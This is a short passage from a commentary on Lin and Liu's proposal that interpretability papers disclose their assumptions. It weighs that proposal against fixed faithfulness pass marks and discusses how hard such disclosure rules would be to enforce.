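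The objection is stronger against fixed pass marks than against disclosing assumptions. A pass mark for faithfulness, for example, could reward incomplete circuits. Stating an assumption sets no such mark, and it gives later researchers something specific to test.

Disclosure rules could still be hard to enforce. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the required section with standard phrases, and suggest that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and tests. They take their coders' disagreement as evidence that papers should state assumptions more clearly, but the disagreement may equally mean that reviewers would differ on whether a paper had met the requirement.
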